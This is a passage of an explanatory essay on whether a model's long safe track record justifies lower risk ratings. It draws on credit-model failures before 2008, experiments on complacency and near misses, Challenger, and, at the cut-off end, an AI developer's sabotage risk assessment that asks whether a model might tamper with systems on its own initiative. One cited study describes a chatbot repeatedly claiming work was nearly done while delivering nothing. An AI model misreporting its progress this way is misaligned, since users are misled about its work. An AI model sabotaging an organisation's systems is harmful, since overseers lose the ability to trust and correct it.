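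Eight steady years from one long expansion are close to a single observation of M, so they can't rule out the second explanation. Another million loans from the same years would make the 2.5% estimate more precise but would hardly improve the estimate of the correlation.

Securities based on subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit histories, dated only from the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) note in *A device for being able to book P&L* that the default records available to modellers came from a period with almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession.

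### How the agencies rated mortgage securities

Many investment managers could buy only securities with good ratings, or only limited amounts of anything else. A bank could therefore sell a tranche much more easily if an agency such as Standard & Poor's rated it AAA, the top grade. Mezzanine tranches of subprime pools were often rated BBB, near the bottom of what these managers could buy. Banks combined BBB tranches from many pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. This created a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), much of which was rated AAA.

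The agencies had separate teams for mortgage securities and for CDOs. As MacKenzie and Spears describe, the CDO teams had learned their methods on pools of corporate debt. When mortgage CDOs became a large business after 2001, these teams accepted the mortgage teams' ratings and modestly adapted their usual technique. In November 2001, Standard & Poor's introduced a Gaussian copula model that assumed the same correlation, 0.3, between two subprime mortgage securities as between two companies in the same industry.

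The one-factor model shows why this was dangerous. A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, but a tranche of a mortgage pool rests on thousands of borrowers whose individual bad luck largely averages out, so it fails mainly when the economy or the housing market does badly. If every large pool depended on the same M, similar pools would have the same default rate, and mezzanine tranches with the same limits would fail together. Their correlation would be one, even if the correlation between individual borrowers were only 0.05.

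Suppose each BBB tranche has a 2% chance of defaulting, which MacKenzie and Spears give as a rough five-year figure for a BBB company. If the correlation between tranches is 0.3, the chance that more than a third of them default is only about 0.1%. If defaulted tranches pay nothing, a bank could call the top two-thirds of the new pool extremely safe. But if the correlation is one, the tranches all default together, so the "safe" part has a 2% chance of failing, 20 times what the rating model implies. If each tranche's true chance of default is also higher, at 10%, that part is 100 times as risky as the model implies. Housing markets differ by region, so the true correlation was below one, but it was probably much closer to one than to 0.3.

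An index based on AAA subprime tranches fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. These figures aren't default rates, and frightened sellers can push a price below what a security will eventually pay. But an AAA rating was supposed to mean that default was extremely unlikely, and losses this large are hard to reconcile with that rating.

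The agencies' CDO teams had experience with the technique, but nearly all of their early experience came from CDOs backed by other assets. As late as 1997–1999, only 3% of new CDOs held mortgage securities or similar assets. None of that early experience showed how the method would perform on mortgage securities when house prices fell.

### When the borrowers behind the scores change

Default models had much more data than correlation models, because every loan provides a record of whether the borrower paid. The failure of default models is therefore more troubling for a bank that trusts its backtests. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) traces part of this failure to a change in what information lenders chose to collect about borrowers.

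Some facts about a borrower are easy to record and pass on, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues call these hard information. A loan officer may also learn that the borrower's employer is about to close, or suspect that the house was valued too highly. This is soft information, which a later buyer of the loan can't easily verify.

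A lender has good reason to collect soft information on loans it keeps, but gains little from collecting it on loans it plans to sell, because investors pay the same price for two loans with the same hard information. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and loan sizes, but 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 40% chance. If the lender finds and refuses the risky 20, 5% of its borrowers will default. If it stops checking and accepts everyone, 12% will default. A model fitted on the earlier loans would still predict 5%, because its inputs haven't changed.

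To test this idea, Rajan and colleagues used a database covering over 90% of securitised subprime loans. They focused on loans issued from 1997 to 2006 to people buying a home to live in. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

They first checked whether lenders had come to rely more on hard information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%. Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, particularly at low scores, where soft information should matter most. If lenders had simply accepted riskier borrowers and charged them more, the rates should have spread out.

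Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model on loans from 1997 to 2000 using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The model's inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. They kept the model fixed and used it to predict which loans issued from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

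The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the shortfall grew. It predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. House prices were still rising during the two years after those loans were issued, so falling prices can't explain the gap. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. For loans issued from 2003 onwards, they were also larger where borrowers had provided little documentation.

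Many banks would refit such a model every year, as the owner's bank does, and Rajan and colleagues also tested this. In a further version, they gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan began, which no lender could have known. The table shows how far actual default rates exceeded predictions, in percentage points.

| Loans issued in | Fitted once, on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
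|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed less than half of the error. Even that overstates how well refitting would have worked in practice, because the model for 2006 loans was fitted to 2005 loans, whose two-year outcomes were not complete until 2007. A real lender would have had to use older data.

As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to the earliest loans and used it to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less common. The average error was close to zero, so a backtest in 2000 would have given the model a good result just before it began to fail.

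In the later version of the paper, Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015) add that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. They describe the failure as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship in past data may break down when people's incentives change. Securitisation relied partly on models that valued loans from recorded facts, and as it grew, it gave lenders less reason to look beyond those facts, so using the models helped change the behaviour they were meant to predict.

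The main weakness of the evidence is that it compares years rather than lenders, because the data don't show how much each lender securitised. Anything else that worsened over the same period could have caused some of the pattern. In *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, Elul (2015) compared individual loans and found that privately securitised prime adjustable-rate mortgages became delinquent at a 30% higher rate than similar loans that lenders had not securitised. But in the baseline estimates for subprime loans, securitised loans defaulted less. This counts against Rajan and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it, because a lender that expects to sell most of its loans may stop collecting soft information on all of them, including the ones it keeps.

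In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) fitted default models on loans from each year between 2004 and 2016 and tested them on loans from every other year. Accuracy often deteriorated quickly, even after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. This happened with both logistic regression and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how facts known at application relate to what happens to borrowers afterwards, such as job loss or a fall in their home's value.

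The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is a change in the economy, a bank can train its model on data from good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock found that this generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. If the cause is a change in how lenders choose borrowers, older data may make the model worse, because lenders screened those earlier borrowers more carefully. A bank needs to know which change it faces, and it can't learn that from the length of its track record.

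The owner's bank could cause the second kind of change without selling any loans. Suppose its officers used to phone applicants' employers when something seemed odd, but never recorded the calls. If the bank lowered the model's risk rating and told officers to stop phoning because the model works well, the scores would look the same but the accepted borrowers would be worse credit risks. To find out how much the calls mattered, the bank could record the officers' reasons for each refusal and continue the calls for a random sample of applicants.

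### What the modellers knew

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for bringing down the financial system and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits. His account suggests that bankers trusted a model they didn't understand. MacKenzie and Spears found something different when they interviewed 114 people in and around the market, including 29 "quants" (bank modellers).

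Five of the eight quants interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The fifth, who was the most junior, came closest to defending it but accepted that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

A common complaint about the copula was that it did not match market prices. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool, so a single correlation should explain all their prices, but quants always had to use a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the mezzanine ones. Options traders had made a similar adjustment to the Black–Scholes formula after 1987. But Black–Scholes also gave traders a way to hedge an option and derived the option's price from the cost of the hedge. The copula had no such foundation, and one quant said it was not really a model, only an elaborate way of filling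 in the gaps between known prices.

The quants kept using the model because so much at the banks depended on it. Traders at different banks used it to compare complicated products and sometimes negotiated a deal by agreeing on a correlation. Risk controllers used it to decide whether a trader had hedged a position properly. The model also affected bonuses. If a bank expected to earn $20 million from a ten-year deal, the trader wanted the bank to record the full amount in the first year, instead of $2 million a year, because few traders stayed for ten years. Auditors would allow this only if the bank could give a credible value for the deal, and they were most comfortable with the model everyone else used.

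A better model could therefore make a bank look worse. One quant explained that as long as other banks set prices with the copula, a trader who hedged with a superior model might lose money for years before being proved right. Banks also sent their valuations of sample CDOs to a monthly service that let them compare their figures with other banks', and their accountants were satisfied if the prices were close to the average. But when most banks use the same model, the comparison mainly shows that they agree. J.P. Morgan had developed the standard version of the copula but at first did not use it for its own valuations. It switched about a year later because everyone else had.

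Banks also had some warning that the model could fail. In May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford, prices moved so sharply that on some days no correlation could make the standard model match them. Banks kept using it. From 2007 the model failed in this way much more often. Modellers then dropped the assumption that creditors always recover 40% of a defaulted debt and let recoveries fall when the economy was weak. This change made the model fit prices again most of the time, and it cost banks less than replacing the model would have.

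MacKenzie and Spears also correct Salmon's account of where the losses came from. The quants' departments mostly traded CDOs based on corporate debt. They lost large sums, around a billion dollars in some cases, but not enough to make a global bank fail. The losses large enough to do that came from mortgage CDOs. Other departments often handled these, and banks seldom analysed them with the quants' methods. In 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had relied on the rating agencies' models.

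The specialists' knowledge did little to protect their banks. Those who understood the copula had no say over the mortgage business, and even in their own departments they had strong reasons to keep using a model they disliked. When the owner of the credit model says the team knows it thoroughly, the committee should ask what happens when someone on the team objects. An analyst's warning about very indebted applicants does little to reduce losses unless the bank sends those applicants to a loan officer or limits how much it lends them.

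The quants' understanding also had limits. They knew that the copula fitted prices badly and underestimated extremes, but knowing this is not the same as predicting that mortgage securities in particular would fail together. Only five of them gave opinions before the crisis, too few to show how common their doubts were across the industry.

### Incentives, fraud and falling house prices

Some people think model error was a minor cause of the losses. They argue that lenders, brokers and bankers earned fees for every loan they passed on, so they had little reason to care whether borrowers repaid, and some of them lied. A perfect model would not have helped if the people supplying its data gained from falsifying it.

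In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied loans made by a major US mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008. They found that the bank relied on brokers who tended to bring in lower-quality loans, and that loans with little documentation led to false information about borrowers. Observable differences in the loans and borrowers explained more than three-quarters of the gap in delinquency between the broker loans and the bank's own. Much of the extra risk was therefore visible in the data.

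People also exploited the rating models, often without breaking any rules. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its CDO model, so a bank could check the likely rating before buying any securities. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees described using software to find the highest-yielding pool of securities that would still get a large AAA tranche. Because investors usually demand a higher yield for risks they can see, the software tended to pick securities whose risk the model understated. LTCM had faced the same danger when it used the same data to choose positions and measure their risk.

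Incentives don't easily explain why so many insiders lost money. If bankers knew the securities were bad, they should have sold them all, yet Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept enough to lose tens of billions of dollars. TheMoneyIllusion's *Mistakes were made* endorses the case against an "inside job" made by the economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen. Losses this large suggest that many people at the banks believed the ratings, although a bank can also lose money on securities its own employees had reason to doubt, since a trader may collect a bonus years before the loss occurs.

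Analysts may also have understood the models reasonably well but been wrong about house prices. Rajan and colleagues cite research by Gerardi and others that found analysts could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in prices. Analysts' reports from the time suggest that they thought such a fall unlikely. Better models of individual borrowers would not have corrected that belief.

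If fraud and incentives caused most of the losses, these cases are weaker evidence that familiar mathematics is dangerous. But they are still a reason not to use a good track record to justify a lower risk rating. Whether lenders stopped asking questions, brokers invented incomes or bankers searched for risks the model missed, the past default rates came from a time when people behaved differently.

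Some of these changes can be detected before borrowers default. *Anticipating market model failure* (Whitmore, 2014) suggests that risk managers watch competitive pressure in the markets a model covers. The owner's bank could also check the incomes of a few hundred random applicants against their employers' records each quarter and compare the results by broker. If one broker's applicants began to overstate their incomes by 20%, the bank would know within months, well before it could learn this from the outcome of a three-year loan.

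## Experiments on familiarity, perceived risk and attention

The failures of trading and mortgage models can't show whether familiarity itself makes people careless. At LTCM and among mortgage lenders, familiarity grew along with profits and competition, and any of the three could have weakened the checks. In an experiment, researchers can keep the actual danger the same and change only how familiar it seems, or how often people encounter it without harm. Some of these experiments test how risky people think something is, and others test whether people still notice when something goes wrong. The evidence that familiarity dulls attention is much stronger than the evidence that it makes things seem safer.

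### Whether new hazards seem riskier

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants rated each on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was, how much people dreaded it and how well science understood it. The ratings were so correlated that two dimensions accounted for about 80% of the variation. Hazards scored high on "unknown risk" if participants saw them as new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects, and high on "dread risk" if they saw them as catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. Slovic made the two dimensions famous in *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review in *Science* that covered 81 hazards.

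The two dimensions in this work only describe how people tell hazards apart. In the 1978 data, perceived risk barely correlated with newness (0.05) but correlated strongly with dread (0.64). Writers still often take the work to mean that new things frighten people. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, for example, attributes widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty.

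Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 US adults and found much the same two dimensions. Their results on newness are mixed. In a model with all nine characteristics, moving a hazard one point towards "new" on a seven-point scale raised its perceived risk by 14.4 points, on a scale where average ratings for the 30 hazards ranged from 17 to 77. In a model with only the two dimensions, hazards that scored higher on "unknown" seemed less risky.

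The contradiction probably arises because new hazards also tend to be the ones people know least about, and 30 hazards are too few to separate the effects of two characteristics that rise and fall together. In the nine-characteristic model, moving a hazard one point towards "not known" to the people exposed to it lowered its perceived risk by 17.3 points, which roughly cancels the effect of newness.

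Familiarity may have more effect on what people will tolerate. Participants in the later study gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, and smoking scored 56. Yet on average they thought handguns needed to be at most 1.1 times safer to be acceptable, and smoking at most 1.3 times. In 1978, 50% of all judgements were that a hazard should be safer, compared with 26% in the replication. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities have become safer and that people have got used to them. They can't say how much each contributed, and the two groups of participants were different. Still, a committee could similarly go on rating a model high-risk, correctly, while gradually ceasing to act on the rating.

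Real technologies differ in much more than familiarity, so Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, used invented food additives. They asked 20 students to imagine reading food labels and rate how harmful ten additives were. Some names were easy to say, such as Magnalroxate, and others were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. On average, the students rated the additives with hard names 4.12 out of 7 for harm and those with easy names 3.70. In a second study, 15 students rated them 4.76 and 3.68, and also thought the hard names sounded newer. The difference in apparent novelty explained part of the difference in perceived harm.

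A third study ruled out the possibility that people simply dislike awkward words. Song and Schwarz gave 35 students the names of imaginary amusement-park rides. The students expected rides with hard names to be more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting.

This seemed to be the cleanest evidence that a feeling of familiarity lowers perceived risk, but it has not held up well. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, Bahník and Vranka (2017) reproduced the effect with the original additive names but not with new ones. In one study, about 600 people rated a random selection from the ten original names and 50 new ones, and hard-to-pronounce names seemed more harmful only among the original ten. In another, 200 Czech participants thought the hard new names sounded newer but no more harmful. For the amusement-park rides, the effect disappeared once the researchers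 controlled for name length. The original result may therefore have come from peculiarities of a few words. If seeming new doesn't make an additive seem dangerous, a committee probably won't lower a model's rating just because its name has become familiar.

Familiarity can even make something seem more dangerous. Bahník and Vranka also asked people what they would expect of things with familiar names. Respondents expected a familiar tourist destination to be safer, but a familiar poison or serial killer to be more dangerous. The effect presumably depends on why the name is familiar.

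Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, surveyed 3,915 people in the Netherlands. Those who said they were more familiar with things like ChatGPT, algorithms and deepfakes expected an increase in automated decision-making in healthcare to be both more helpful and riskier. The link with risk was weak, as one standard deviation more familiarity went with about 0.1 points more perceived risk on a seven-point scale. People who used chatbots more for health questions saw slightly less risk.

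In the survey, knowing about AI was associated with seeing more risk in it, and using AI with seeing less. This suggests that bank staff who use a model every day may come to see it as less risky. But the survey questioned people only once, and those who worry less about AI may be more willing to use it. Being familiar with deepfakes also partly means being familiar with a harm, which could raise perceived risk.

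### Learning about rare events from experience

Parents who read up on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor may know the same figure but have vaccinated children for years without seeing a case. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, used this example to introduce the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience.

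Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

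One reason was that the students stopped looking early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In one problem with a 10% chance of a large win, 18 of 25 students never saw the win.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that sampling error explained almost all of the effect. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities they had seen. The students' estimates were typically within about six percentage points of the frequencies they had observed. Most of their choices also fitted prospect theory, the standard account in which people give rare events too much weight, when the researchers used the students' estimates instead of the true probabilities. On this view, the students judged their evidence reasonably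 well but had too little of it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that sampling error did not fully explain the effect.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the best evidence on this dispute, combining more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, as Fox and Hadar had argued, but a gap remained when sampling error was almost absent. There were also signs that people weighted probabilities differently after experience when choosing between a risky option and a safe one, which is roughly the choice between relaxing a control and keeping it.

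The two causes need different remedies. If committee members have never seen a severe failure, the bank can show them records from older recessions or from other lenders. These records may not be enough if people discount a rare event even when they know about it. In experiments with repeated choices between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, people tended to accept the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. A committee that reads a stress test every January and then has another good year is in a similar position.

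These gambles were for small sums, and a 10% chance is not rare compared with the once-in-fifty-years failure a bank might fear. But the sampling problem should be worse for rarer events, because fewer people will have seen one.

### Explaining a familiar device

The owner of the credit model also claims that the team knows it thoroughly. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, tested a similar claim about everyday devices. In their first study, graduate students rated their understanding of how devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of several devices, answered a question that required detailed knowledge, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

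People's ratings fell much less when Rozenblit and Keil asked them about procedures, such as how to bake cookies, or the plots of films, so the difficulty of writing an explanation probably wasn't the main reason for the drop. People seem to be especially bad at judging how well they understand mechanisms. One likely reason is that they can usually see a device when they think about it, so they mistake what they see for what they know. They also rarely have to explain it to anyone. Later researchers have found the same illusion for natural phenomena and government policies.

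An analyst on a validation team could easily have this illusion. The analyst may be able to describe how gradient boosting adds one tree after another, and may have run the credit model every week for years, but still be unable to explain why it gives an applicant with two short jobs a lower score than one with no recorded job. The experiments suggest that the analyst won't notice this gap until someone asks for the explanation.

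Rozenblit and Keil's results concern people's own reports of how much they understand, the kind of evidence the owner is offering. The results don't show that familiarity makes understanding worse. Someone who has used locks for forty years may understand them better than someone who has never seen one.

### Watching automation that usually works

Automation complacency is a failure to watch an automated system closely enough because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested for it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. A few dozen non-pilots did a simplified flight task on a computer. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel while an automated system monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation missed a fault, and the participants had to notice and correct it themselves.

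The automation caught 14 of 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants and 9 of 16 for others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels. People whose automation was steady noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed nearly all the faults the automation missed, so an inability to recognise faults did not explain the 33% rate.

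In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a fault doesn't prove anyone was complacent. A person with three tasks should look less often at the gauges that rarely need attention, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at the gauges and show that people look less often.

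This is a fair objection, and a bank could use it to defend a reviewer who skims the monitoring report on a model that has been fine for 30 quarters. But even people whose automation missed 7 faults in 16 overlooked many of the faults it missed, although a system that poor deserves close watching. And even if the reviewer has acted sensibly, catching a third of the problems instead of four-fifths makes the control less effective and raises the bank's residual risk.

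The experiment also suggests that occasional faults keep people alert. Airport security services use this idea by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A bank could similarly plant a few known errors in its monitoring data each year and record how many the reviewers find.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation is faster and more automatic than complacency, and researchers can partly observe it in the brain. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

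A drop in brain activity can be harmless, because people need less effort to recognise a warning they have already read. How they respond to the warning matters more. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a five-day laboratory study and a three-week field experiment on people installing phone apps. In the laboratory, attention to warnings fell over the week but partly recovered between days. In the field, people became substantially less likely to heed warnings about apps that asked for worrying permissions. This decline was much smaller among people whose warnings changed in design.

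Some familiar warnings remain effective. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Responses must therefore depend on more than repetition, probably including factors such as how clear a warning is and how often it is a false alarm.

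People may notice a warning without changing what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged overconfident, flattering or possibly false answers. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of such problems, but the researchers found no clear change in their behaviour. The study was short and didn't test habituation, but it is a reason not to accept a committee's statement that it is aware of a model's weaknesses as evidence that those weaknesses are under control.

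### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss can be good evidence that a disaster is possible, but people often count it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to evaluate a project manager who had skipped some checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were always the same, but each participant read one of three outcomes: the mission succeeded, it failed, or a fault nearly ended it and only luck saved it. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

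In another scenario, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Everyone had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms by luck found the odds less worrying and were more willing to drive on.

The wording of a report can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became less complacent when the description of a near miss emphasised how close the harm had come. Suppose the credit model approves 300 applicants using a faulty income field, and a loan officer happens to notice before the bank pays out the loans. In its quarterly report, the bank could write that controls worked and it lost nothing, or that 300 faulty approvals passed every automatic check and the officer found them while looking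 for something else.

Slovic argued in 1987 that a train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear plant can alarm a whole country because people take it as a sign of worse to come. A committee could make the same mistake by treating an odd result from a familiar model as bad luck when it would have investigated the same result from a new one.

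Some people who use AI every day also keep using it after serious errors. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants who felt that AI had made them more capable changed little about how they used chatbots after errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly indicated the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it had delivered nothing. The owner made the presentation alone and kept using the chatbot.

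That may have been sensible, since the owner felt AI had brought much larger benefits. But setting an earlier deadline the next time would also have been sensible. The study can't show how common such loyalty is, because it didn't include people who had given up on chatbots. Several of the researchers also work at Google, which sells AI products.

### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known evidence on how repeated near misses affect an organisation is a historical case study, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996), which draws on years of work with NASA's records and interviews. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold.

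By design, hot gas was not supposed to damage these rings at all, but engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved further flights. When later flights returned with more damage, they repeated the process and accepted a little more. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to treat violations of its own earlier standard as normal.

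Vaughan's main argument is that people did this while following the rules. They ran tests, did calculations, held formal reviews and wrote everything down. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the one before it, and hardly anyone compared the latest damage with the original expectation that there would be no damage.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, gave an example of the reasoning. On one flight, hot gas eroded a ring to about a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. NASA staff described this as a safety factor of three. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion showed that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint, yet it was treated as a measure of safety.

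The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching because the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight. Their supporting data were patchy, and the company's managers overruled them. By then the shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew.

Other accounts disagree with Vaughan and put more blame on pressure to launch on schedule and on the managers who overruled the engineers. Vaughan's study shows in detail how a careful organisation can relax a standard step by step. Like the inquiries into trading losses, however, it has no comparison group, so it can't show how often this ends badly.

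A model's error limits can slip in the same way. Suppose the bank's original plan said that predicted and actual default rates should differ by no more than half a percentage point. One year the gap is 0.6 points, and the committee finds a good explanation and accepts the gap. The next year it is 0.8, which doesn't seem much worse than 0.6. After five years the committee may be comparing a gap of 1.5 points with last year's 1.3 instead of with the original limit.

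### When experience does produce skill

Experience can also make people very good at judging risk. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. They spent several years trying to resolve their differences and largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a review of existing research.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that experience produces real skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Experienced nurses in neonatal units can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it, because they see many babies and soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares or make long-range political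 forecasts seldom become reliably good at it, even with long experience. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because people can feel equally sure without it.

By this standard, the bank's staff could be experts on some parts of the credit model. Someone who checks hundreds of payslips a week, and soon learns which ones the model misread, should become good at spotting its errors. But nobody at the bank can have learned from practice to predict when the $40 million failure will come, because it hasn't happened, and even ordinary loans take three years to show their results.

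Kahneman and Klein add that people can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another without noticing the difference. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A committee that has learned to trust an analyst's judgement about data errors may therefore trust them too much about recessions.

Feedback can be misleading as well as slow. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so passed on the disease. A bank could do something similar if it cut the credit limits of customers its model rated as risky. Some of them might then default because they could no longer borrow, which would make the model seem right.

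### From students to risk committees

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. They usually worked alone, for minutes or days, and had little to lose. Members of a risk committee, by contrast, have training, written records, colleagues who can disagree with them and a supervisor who may ask questions later.

Professionals do seem to judge overall risk differently from the public. Slovic's 1987 review described a comparison in which experts' ratings of hazards closely followed annual deaths, while the public's ratings depended more on dread. The research on perceived risk may therefore reveal little about bankers. But the comparison included only 15 experts, and they could draw on good statistics for hazards such as driving. A committee has no such statistics for a model failure that has never happened, so it may have to rely more on impressions.

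Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) found that people with more education accurately judged their understanding of generally familiar topics, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject. They seemed not to realise how much detail they had forgotten. This is a particular concern for a team that built a model eight years ago and has mostly operated it since.

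In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't remove it. It occurs when other tasks compete for attention, as they normally do for a validation team. The results apply best to people who read alerts and monitoring reports every week. A committee that meets four times a year doesn't monitor continuously, and the laboratory studies don't show whether its members get used to a quarterly report in the same way. The near-miss research is closer to a committee's work because participants judge decisions from a written account, and Dillon and Tinsley found the effect among NASA staff as well as students.

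The problem of small samples affects everyone because it comes from the evidence, not the observer. A committee could reduce it by combining its members' experience, provided that experience doesn't all come from the same bank during the same calm period.

None of these experiments asked a committee to rate a model, but a bank could run such a test cheaply. It could give two groups of experienced reviewers files on the same model, with identical test results, data and outcomes. The first group's file would describe the technique as standard in the industry, and the second group's as new. If the first group gave lower risk ratings or asked for fewer checks, the bank could estimate how much the label alone affects its reviewers.

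## What track records have shown for AI systems in use

Every few months, companies that build large language models have to decide how much the last model's lack of disasters proves about a new model that resembles it, which is much the same question the credit model's owner faces. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes its reasoning on this question. In 2026, new evidence tested one of its arguments within months.

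### An argument from earlier models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its staff used the model heavily to write code. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model assesses the risk that it would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions on its own initiative, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

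Part of the support comes from a section headed "Experience with prior models". The argument has four steps:

1. Many people have used Anthropic's earlier models, including the previous version, Opus 4.5, and some of that use was in high-stakes settings.
2. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody has seen any.
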